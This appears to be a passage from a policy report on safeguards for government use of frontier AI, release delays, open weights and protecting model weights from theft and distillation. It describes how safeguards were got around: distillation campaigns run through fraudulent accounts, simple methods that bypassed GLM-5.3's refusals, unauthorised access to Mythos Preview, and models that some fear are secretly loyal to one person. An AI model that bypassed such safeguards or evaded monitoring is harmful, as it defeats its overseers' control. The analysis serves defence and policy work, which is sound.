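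| Safeguard | Abuse it would stop | Effect on the June restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | Stretching an old power to control new models | Commerce would have needed a power written for AI |
| Equal access for the legislature and courts | Keeping the best tools from those who check the executive | Congress could have tested the jailbreak itself |
| Logs open to inspectors | Secret surveillance of opponents | None, as they cover the state's own use |
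| Ban on partisan use | Campaign work, or early access only for allies | Officials would have needed neutral criteria for their lists |
| Several suppliers | A single AI workforce loyal to one leader | Agencies could have switched to another model |
| Expiry date | An emergency order that becomes permanent | The order would have lapsed without renewal |
| Judicial review | Orders that lack evidence or punish a critic | A judge could have examined Amazon's findings |

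A statute would need to define the danger that justifies an order and name the official who can issue it. It should also be the only legal basis for such an order. Otherwise an administration that disliked its limits could go back to export controls, procurement law or the Defense Production Act. The statute should use the Center for American Progress's wording, which would apply the same protections "regardless of the authority used". Anthropic also wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, and its draft bill would have a federal judge hear these cases.

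Equal access means that Congress and the courts' experts get the same version of a model as the executive, on the same day, with enough computing power to use it. They should also keep their access when officials restrict a model for everybody else. In a parliamentary system, where the government usually controls the majority, opposition parties and the state auditor should have access too. Many legislators would need help using the models. Forethought suggests training, technical fellowships and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.

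Logs of government AI use are only useful if someone outside the agency can read them. Forethought would require comprehensive logs and treat them as federal records, so deleting them would generally be illegal. It would also give the Government Accountability Office more capacity to audit national security uses and let whistleblowers take classified concerns to Congress. Inspectors inside the executive branch are less secure because the president can dismiss them, as President Trump did with about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

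Inspectors also need to read enough of the logs. Suppose an agency uses AI in 500 sessions to search for damaging material on opposition politicians. If inspectors read a random sample of one in 1,000 sessions, they have a 39% chance of seeing at least one of them. If they read one in 100, the chance is over 99%. AI reviewers could screen every session and refer suspicious ones to the inspectors, but they should come from a different supplier than the model they are checking. The logs would reveal intelligence operations to any spy who stole them, so the logs need the same protection as the operations.

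Forethought's rule that government AI shouldn't serve partisan interests is harder to write, because almost everything a president does may help at the next election. A workable ban would list the prohibited tasks, such as drafting campaign strategy, targeting voters and choosing whom to investigate based on their party or opinions. The Hatch Act already restricts political activity by federal employees, but it exempts the president and vice-president, so the new ban should cover AI that works directly for them. Access lists could give a party committee a model only if its main rival gets it too.

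Buying from several suppliers protects against loss of service and limits the damage one bad model can do. If three companies' models ran different parts of an army, a model that was badly trained or secretly loyal to someone wouldn't control all of it. Forethought adds that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. But diversity helps less if every contract demands the same obedience. If a government excludes every supplier with stricter rules, its models may all comply with the same illegal order.

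An order to restrict a model could expire after 14 days. The official who issued it could renew it once, and only Congress could extend it further. This would limit the executive more than the congressional override that the Center for American Progress proposes. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can't cancel executive action by a vote alone. It has to pass a new law, which the president can veto. With an expiry date, the president has to persuade Congress to keep the order in force after the renewal, and the order ends if Congress does nothing.

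Judicial review has to be quick and examine the evidence. Judge Lin ruled in August on a dispute that began in February, and several new models came out in between. The statute behind the June order exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies, so a new law would have to explicitly restore the right to challenge them. A court could hear the company within seven days, in private where necessary, and require officials to show that the model poses a danger that other available models don't. Without such a standard, judges may simply accept the government's fears as reasonable, as the majority did in Washington.

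A leader who intends to seize power might ignore all these rules. Forethought concedes that such a leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks some would be hard for one person to remove and others might deter an attempt by leaving no clear opportunity. The most robust safeguards are technical. If armed drones won't operate inside the country, or need separate approval from two officials who don't answer to each other, a president can't use them against parliament just by giving an order.

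## How to weigh misuse against concentration of power before wider release

Rules on how officials use a model don't determine when everyone else should get it. Wider access gives the model to more attackers and more defenders. Narrow access keeps a dangerous capability from outsiders but leaves the advantage with a few companies and officials. A legislature has to weigh both risks, because considering only misuse would lead it to delay every release, while considering only concentration of power would lead it to force every release.

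### Ways to release a model

A developer can widen access through a limited release or an API without giving up control. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and admits more people as safeguards or defences improve. Releasing the weights openly widens access the most, because anyone can download the model, change it and run it privately.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why nobody can reverse an open release. Users can remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

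| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Chosen partners | Monitor, restrict or withdraw | Makes the privileged group slightly larger |
| Staged | A growing number of groups | Stop before the next stage | Reduces it gradually, if the stages continue |
| General API | Anyone who can pay, with safeguards | Monitor, restrict or withdraw | Reduces it, but the developer can cut users off |
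| Open weights | Anyone with enough chips | Almost nothing | Reduces it most, because nobody can cut users off |

### How long to wait

A simple calculation can show what the best delay depends on. Suppose a developer gives selected defenders a new model at once and releases it to everyone else t months later. Let M be the expected harm from misuse if everyone got the model immediately. Defenders fix flaws during the delay, which halves that harm every h months. Meanwhile, exclusive access adds expected harm c per month, because the insiders might use it to gain power over others. The total is:

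H(t) = M × 2^(−t/h) + c × t

Waiting is worthwhile as long as another day of delay prevents more harm from misuse than it adds through concentration of power. The two amounts are equal when t = h × log₂(0.69 × M / (h × c)), where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If t is negative, the developer should release the model immediately. The wait should also end once a rival publishes an equally capable model without safeguards, because attackers then have the capability anyway and further delay doesn't reduce misuse.

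All the numbers in this example are invented. Let M be 100, h two months and c 10 per month, and suppose rivals catch up after six months. Immediate release causes 100 units of harm. A two-month delay causes 70, of which 50 come from misuse and 20 from concentration, and a six-month delay causes 72.5. A delay of about 3.6 months causes the least harm, 65 units. The table changes one assumption at a time.

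| Change to the example | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months |
| Misuse would do four times as much harm | 6 months, when rivals catch up |
| Defenders need six months to halve the harm | 1.2 months |
| Rivals catch up after two months | 2 months |
| Insiders add 30 units of harm a month | 0.4 months |
| Insiders add 3 units of harm a month | 6 months, when rivals catch up |
| Safeguards stop 80% of misuse | None |

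The best delay is shorter when defenders are slower, because delay reduces harm only if defenders use the time, and slow defenders accomplish little each month. If the developer withheld the model from defenders too, waiting would only postpone the harm.

Nobody can measure M or c, and people who disagree about release often disagree mainly about these two numbers. The formula also assumes that the danger from insiders grows steadily. If AI speeds up AI research as much as some forecasters expect, each month of exclusive access would add more danger than the last, which would favour a shorter delay.

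### Cyber and biological capability

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A model that finds a flaw can help a criminal exploit it or help the owner fix it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. A security team's requests often look like an attacker's, so refusals also hinder defenders.

Biological defences are slower than software patches because vaccines take a long time to develop, test and distribute. If defenders needed two years to halve the harm from a biological capability, a six-month delay in release would reduce that harm by only 16%. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that biology probably favours attackers more than cybersecurity does, but that refusals in biology do less harm to defenders. A developer can block the few subjects that would help someone make a weapon and still release a model that answers almost every other question.

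AISI has found rapid progress in cyber capability. In April 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that its simulated networks had no active defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

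In December AISI published results from a harder test, which simulated a research company with several layers of protection and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the company's research network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

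The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

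The evidence for biology is more mixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing lab procedures and troubleshooting experiments. But these tests don't show whether a beginner could follow the advice in a laboratory.

The research organisation Active Site tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, it assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of the time. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus. The people managing the trial didn't know who was in which group.

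The models made no significant difference to the main result, with four of the 77 people with AI completing the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

This result is reassuring about complete beginners using models from mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about people with some training, or about models from late 2026, for which there is no known trial of the same kind. So few people finished in either group that the trial could also have missed a real effect. A developer shouldn't treat it as a reason to remove biological safeguards, especially since they inconvenience most users so little.

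### Project Glasswing as a release policy

Project Glasswing is the best test of withholding a model while defenders prepare. Anthropic said in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody had safeguards strong enough to stop serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview, and that other developers would soon have similar models. It therefore gave about 50 organisations a head start in fixing software that many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more places in June.

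Partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that these figures came from only 33 organisations, and that over 9,300 patches had come out so far. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

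Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and found far more possible flaws than people could check and fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November. Over the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

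VulnCheck sells information about software flaws. The ledger probably undercounts the fixes: in September, Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings when the ledger listed 202 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By late November, Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches among 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, still only about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

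Many of the findings were also less serious than Claude had rated them. Among the flaws for which the ledger showed both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

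These results suggest that the head start was most useful to organisations that could fix their own code. Volunteer projects needed more people to check reports and write patches, and a longer delay alone wouldn't have provided them. A law that allows a limited release for defenders could therefore require the developer to pay for some of this work.

Wider access might have helped too. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, helped business customers patch over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of the Claude Security tool. Anthropic says this was because the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

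It is also unclear how many of the Glasswing flaws a public model would have found. In his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He objects that Anthropic published too few details for anyone to check its claims. AISI did measure one of its largest jumps in cyber capability with Mythos Preview, but it found a similar jump with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month. A company achieves less by restricting its model when a competitor has reached the same level.

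In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals, which brought it closer to a staged release. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers: defensive work, authorised simulated attacks, and tests of systems, such as power grids, whose failure could endanger lives.

Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated operations five times each. Under ordinary public access, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts. With permission for defensive work, the model completed four attempts and safeguards interrupted the other 46. With permission for simulated attacks, the model was never blocked and completed 34.

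Someone still has to decide who belongs in each tier. Anthropic reviews applicants for the least restricted one together with the US government, and individual researchers can't apply for permission to simulate attacks. The programme gives defenders an advantage over criminals, but it also lets one company and one government influence who can defend themselves with the best tools. Publishing the criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal to an outside body would limit that power, as it would for researcher access.

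### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model can't keep a capability restricted once another developer publishes the weights of a model that has it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. AISI estimated the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

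AISI based the newer figure mainly on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack that AISI thinks would take an expert 20 hours, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, also compared GLM-5.2's cyber capability to that of Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

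Britain's cyber security centre expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Astra began its roll-out on 3 September 2026, so open models would catch up between early January and early March if they lag by four to six months, or in early April if they lag by seven. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

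The Mythos case shows how uncertain the dates are. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That would put the open release about 20 weeks after Glasswing began. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had now arrived. Barry instead estimates that GLM-5.3 is at about the level of the closed frontier in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

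These lags are measured from one release to another, so they leave out the weeks when only the developer's staff had the closed model. If a developer never releases a model, there may be no public date to measure from. If ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese developers learn from American releases, withholding models would also lengthen the lag.

However, withholding a model prevents less misuse than the lag alone suggests. If the developer released it through an API with safeguards, most attackers would still have to wait for an open equivalent, so withholding it would stop only the misuse that got past the safeguards. For example, if open weights are six months behind and safeguards stop 90% of misuse, withholding the API would prevent only the remaining 10% during those six months. This favours a safeguarded release if the safeguards work, and a delay otherwise.

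Defenders may also have less time than the lag suggests. Open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users in an update, so attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Delaying a frontier release for longer won't help users much if their updates arrive too late. Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, which would put more pressure on maintainers to fix them quickly.

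### The dispute over open weights

Advocates of openness can point to Hugging Face, which successfully used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. An organisation with its own copy of a model can also run it without sending private data to a developer and keep using a version it trusts.

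The best argument for open models is that nobody can switch them off. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer after a government order, but neither a company nor an official could have done that to weights already on users' computers. This protects a hospital from losing its security tools and the political opposition from a government that wants to keep the best AI for itself.

Konwinski makes a related argument that secrecy about AI will leave more errors uncorrected. He says medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He wants a well-funded research commons where scientists can work at the frontier without joining one of a few companies, though he doesn't want openness at all costs.

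Advocates of restriction reply that the same permanence makes open weights dangerous. If someone discovers after release that a model can help make a weapon, the developer can't recall it. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods usually got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in their tests, and users who have the weights can often train refusals away. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's view overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, so giving both the same model favours the gang.

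The lag between open models and the frontier sharpens this disagreement. A long lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it leaves open models too weak to offset the advantage of those with the frontier model. Open models were once a year behind and are now four months behind, which makes them more dangerous but also a better protection against a powerful company. A policy that aims to make open models harmless by keeping them far behind therefore can't also count on them to disperse power.

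Some open developers are looking for a compromise. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay. In the invented example, where defenders halve the harm every two months, a two-week delay would reduce the harm by about 15%. That is a small gain, but the delay also adds very little to concentration of power.

Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before its planned open release. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the safety measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has independently verified the scores. Filtering may slow the spread of a dangerous skill, but the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

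Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, propose public-interest institutions as an alternative to either trusting a few companies or releasing every model's weights. These institutions could study frontier models in depth and share what they learn, without necessarily publishing weights or the most valuable trade secrets. Asawa and Gonzalez leave the design to others. Such institutions would spread knowledge more safely than open weights, but they would need protection from both the companies and the governments that paid for them. They also wouldn't give a small business its own copy of a model to use in an emergency.

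### Misuse over weeks and over years

According to the AI Futures essay, the effect of a delay on misuse depends on how far ahead one looks. Delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk over the following weeks and months. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because gradual public use shows people what models can do and lets more defenders prepare. In the long term, the essay says, delay would probably make misuse worse. By then, most of the danger might come from weapons invented by superintelligent AI, and a society's general ability to cope with AI might matter more than any particular defence.

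The long-term judgement is the most speculative, since it relies on technologies that don't exist. The short-term judgement also needs updating. In June 2026 the essay called the catastrophic risk from models like Mythos "quite low", but AISI has since watched stronger models defeat a much better-protected network. This makes a short delay easier to justify for the newest cyber capabilities, though it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

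The essay also considers a policy designed only to prevent misuse. Developers would limit their public models so that these never extended the frontier, while defenders used the much better private ones. The essay warns that this would be expensive and require great discipline. If a company later abandoned the policy, or a government changed its mind, the public would get several generations of progress at once.

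A large jump in capability could do more harm than the same progress in small steps, because banks, schools and police forces can learn from each small step. Holding models back takes away that practice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the harm from a release grows with the square of the improvement since the last one. Four releases that each improve by one unit would do four units of harm in total, while one release that improves by four units would do 16.

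A legislature that permits a delay should therefore make it less dangerous. It could suspend research use during the delay, as with an extension to a cap on internal-only use. If that cut the insiders' monthly harm in the earlier example from 10 units to 3, the total harm at the best delay would fall from 65 units to about 30. Defenders could keep using the model, as long as nobody stole the weights. The permission should end when an open model matches the developer's in the field that justified the delay, even if the developer's safeguards aren't perfect, because attackers would no longer need the developer's model.

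## How to keep wider access from leading to theft of model weights

Giving defenders a head start only helps if nobody steals the model in the meantime. Security advocates also object more generally that every outsider with access makes theft more likely. Whether they are right depends on the kind of access, because the objection covers four different losses:

- Theft of weights gives the thief the whole model, which then runs without the developer or its safeguards.
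- Distillation copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.
- A leak of research ideas tells a rival how the developer builds its models.
- Misuse of a legitimate account lets a customer, or someone who has stolen the customer's credentials, do harm with a model that stays on the developer's servers.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each kind of access adds to each risk.

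| Access | Theft of weights | Distillation | Leaked ideas | Account misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with safeguards, for many users | Little | Much | Little | Some |
| API with fewer safeguards, for a few researchers | Little | Some | Little | Much per user |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Some | Little | Much | Little |
| A copy on a partner's or government's computers | Much | Much, if the developer can't see the requests | Some | Much, for the same reason |

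### Users and copies

API users never receive the weights, so adding more users creates more passwords for a thief to steal but no more copies of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists reconstructing a model from its answers as a possible attack, but the experts interviewed for the report were very unsure how feasible such attacks are.

A partner that runs the model on its own computers needs a complete copy. RAND treats extra copies with weaker security as a separate route to theft, because the developer's own security doesn't protect them. It counts one known leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably a second, both of which began with outsiders who had copies. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. In early 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, said that an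 employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model.

Even a small risk of theft at each site adds up quickly as more sites host the weights. If we assume that each site has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, and that the sites' risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft among n sites in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 20 sites, this is about 18% in one year and 45% over three years.

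The risks at different hosting sites are probably correlated, because the sites may run the same operating system, use the same chips and hire the same contractors. RAND notes that users reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their connections. The WannaCry attack of 2017 exploited a flaw in Windows and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A similar flaw in shared software could expose every hosting site at once.

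A flaw that all the sites share can make the total risk higher or lower than 18%. If half of each site's 1% comes from such a flaw, the chance of at least one theft falls to 10%, because the failures tend to happen together. But an inspector who estimates each site's risk from its own guards, staff and passwords could miss the shared flaw. In that case the true total is higher than 18%, and closing sites helps less than expected.

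| Assumption | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 independent sites at 1% each | 18% |
| The same, but half of each site's risk comes from a shared flaw | 10% |
| 20 independent sites at 1%, plus a 5% risk from an overlooked shared flaw | 22% |
| Two independent sites at 1%, plus the same 5% | 7% |
| 19 independent sites at 1% and one at 10% | 26% |

In the last row, a single careless host adds slightly more risk than ten careful ones together. A law that requires hosting should therefore set a security standard for every host, rather than only limit the number of sites.

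### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study gave the industry terms for describing such standards. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, described 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts |
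| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no measures would seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens.

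It is hard to tell how much security had improved by 2026. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, companies don't publicly state their security levels. Google gave a partial answer in 2025, when its documentation described Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2", as AI Frontiers reported. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. It requires companies to keep weights only on servers, but the FAR.AI speaker said researchers sometimes still had them on their laptops.

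The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard for AI data centres, appeared in May 2026. Much work remains between drafting a standard and running a data centre that meets it. A legislature therefore shouldn't assume that any developer can protect its weights from a determined state, and it has even less reason to assume that a university or government department hosting a copy can.

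### Unauthorised access to Mythos

People can gain unauthorized access to a limited-release model without stealing its weights, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat got into the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group also used information from an earlier breach at another company to guess where Anthropic kept the model. They reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks later.

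The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group gained access through the contractor's systems and that Anthropic had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. Neither account suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out, which would have been impossible if the group had its own copy.

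David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. That is a good reason to count people as well as organisations when setting the size of an access programme. Lindner also concluded that China must have gained access, but gave no evidence.

Government users can also leak access. In July 2025, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. A developer can stop such a leak by cancelling the exposed credentials.

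### Distillation campaigns

There is much more evidence about distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

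The later figures are larger. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes an Alibaba campaign that Anthropic had disclosed earlier, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The number of exchanges per account shows how ordinary each account could look.

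| Activity Anthropic reported | Exchanges | Accounts | Approximate daily average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day from May to July | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 850 |
| Moonshot, ten days of redirected customer requests | Nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |

Many honest customers send more than six or even 26 requests a day, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. In the February cases, it compared internet addresses, payment methods, timing and technical details of the requests. Sometimes other companies had seen the same people on their own services. A prompt asking for expert data analysis looked harmless on its own, but looked suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of it.

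These accusations come from a company that competes with the developers it names and has campaigned for export controls on China. They have some official support. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies named six Chinese companies in a September advisory. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected such claims.

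The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved anyone's model. DeepSeek's technical report puts its V4 model about three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. Someone training on copied answers still needs a capable model of their own and the chips to train it, while someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run them.

Access rules could still make distillation more rewarding by making better models available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Safeguards may limit the damage. According to Infobae, Zhipu first targeted Claude Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences harder to get around and switched to the older Opus 4.6. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a distillation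 case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, but the report covers only cases that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish.

### Leaked research ideas

An API user learns what a model can do but sees little of how the developer built it. Employees, embedded evaluators and anyone who breaks into the company's internal systems can learn much more. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about its model designs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

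Ideas are harder to guard than weights. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a developer can watch for large transfers, but an engineer can remember a model's architecture. A later RAND report defines five security levels for research insights too, and explains that such insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Rules that give rivals or evaluators access to a developer's methods therefore need a separate justification for exposing them, because good protection for the weights won't keep the methods secret.

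### Protections and their costs

The developer should keep the weights by default, because this avoids the risk from extra copies. But users then depend on the developer, which can also see their requests. An agency that handles state secrets may be unable to accept this, and a legislature that fears a developer might abuse its power may not want that developer to control everyone's access.

If an outside body does need its own copy, it should use hosting as secure as the developer's. RAND recommends keeping copies in a few closely monitored places and letting people use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It also recommends confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it, though in mid-2024 RAND considered this technology not yet ready for wide use. Secure hosting is expensive and slows down updates, so small public bodies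 would probably have to share a site, which would also reduce the number of copies.

Verifying users makes fake accounts harder to create. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers exploited these routes most often. An access right would serve many of the same groups, so honest students and independent researchers would face much of the paperwork and delay. Toner (2026) described this to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. A regulator could shorten the delay by checking each person once for all developers.

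Identity checks also don't stop genuine customers from selling the model's outputs. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic alleges SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. An access agreement can forbid such sales, but it would be hard to enforce against a buyer in another country.

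Caps on use work better once each account belongs to a verified person. If each researcher can send 100 requests a day and 100 of them secretly work for a distiller, together they could collect 10,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, they would need over 40 years to match the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, but only 15 days to match the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek. A cap can therefore prevent a huge campaign but not a small, well-targeted one. It also leaves researchers with less access than the developer's staff if the staff have no such limit, so researchers who need more should be able to get it after a closer check.

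A developer can also cap the rate at which data leaves its servers, which makes stealing the weights slower. Suppose each active user receives 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token. Serving 100 users at once takes 40 kilobytes a second, and a thief who used all of that capacity would need over nine months to move one terabyte. Serving 10,000 users takes four megabytes a second, which would cut the thief's time to about three days.

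Wider API access can therefore weaken this protection even though users never receive the weights. Some of RAND's experts called such limits very useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A developer could still serve many people by splitting them among servers with separate limits, but if each server held a full copy of the weights, every one of them would need equally strong protection.

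Logging lets a developer find campaigns that it couldn't detect from any single account. MeriTalk reports that the companies in the US advisory spread their activity across several AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so developers may also need to share warning signs with one another. Logging can also lead developers to suspect researchers wrongly. In February, Anthropic noticed DeepSeek asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes useful training data. A safety researcher testing whether a model describes its reasoning honestly might send very similar requests. The project plans that researchers register would help the monitoring team tell the two apart.

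Logs can also expose secrets. When Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic received a question from a user it linked to China's army, along with working credentials for a Russian government database. A government that uses a foreign company's API knowingly takes a similar risk, which may justify paying for its own secure copy of the model.

Finally, developers should be able to cancel a suspicious key immediately. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used an AI key stolen from another organisation for about three weeks. Keys that expire every day would have shortened this, but they would also interrupt long experiments. When a developer cancels a key, the law should require it to give the rightful user a new one within a day of confirming that person's identity, so that a stolen password doesn't end a researcher's right to access.

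Revocation is much less reliable for a hosted copy. The developer could require the host's hardware to get the developer's approval every week before running the model. But this would also let the developer switch off a government's model during a dispute, which is one of the dangers a separate copy is meant to remove.

### If secrecy already fails

Kokotajlo argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that developers and officials will exaggerate how much openness would harm security. He thinks China will probably learn what is happening anyway, though he accepts that its spies might not get the weights or code. His argument therefore supports publishing what a model can do and letting researchers use it through an API, but not making more copies of it.

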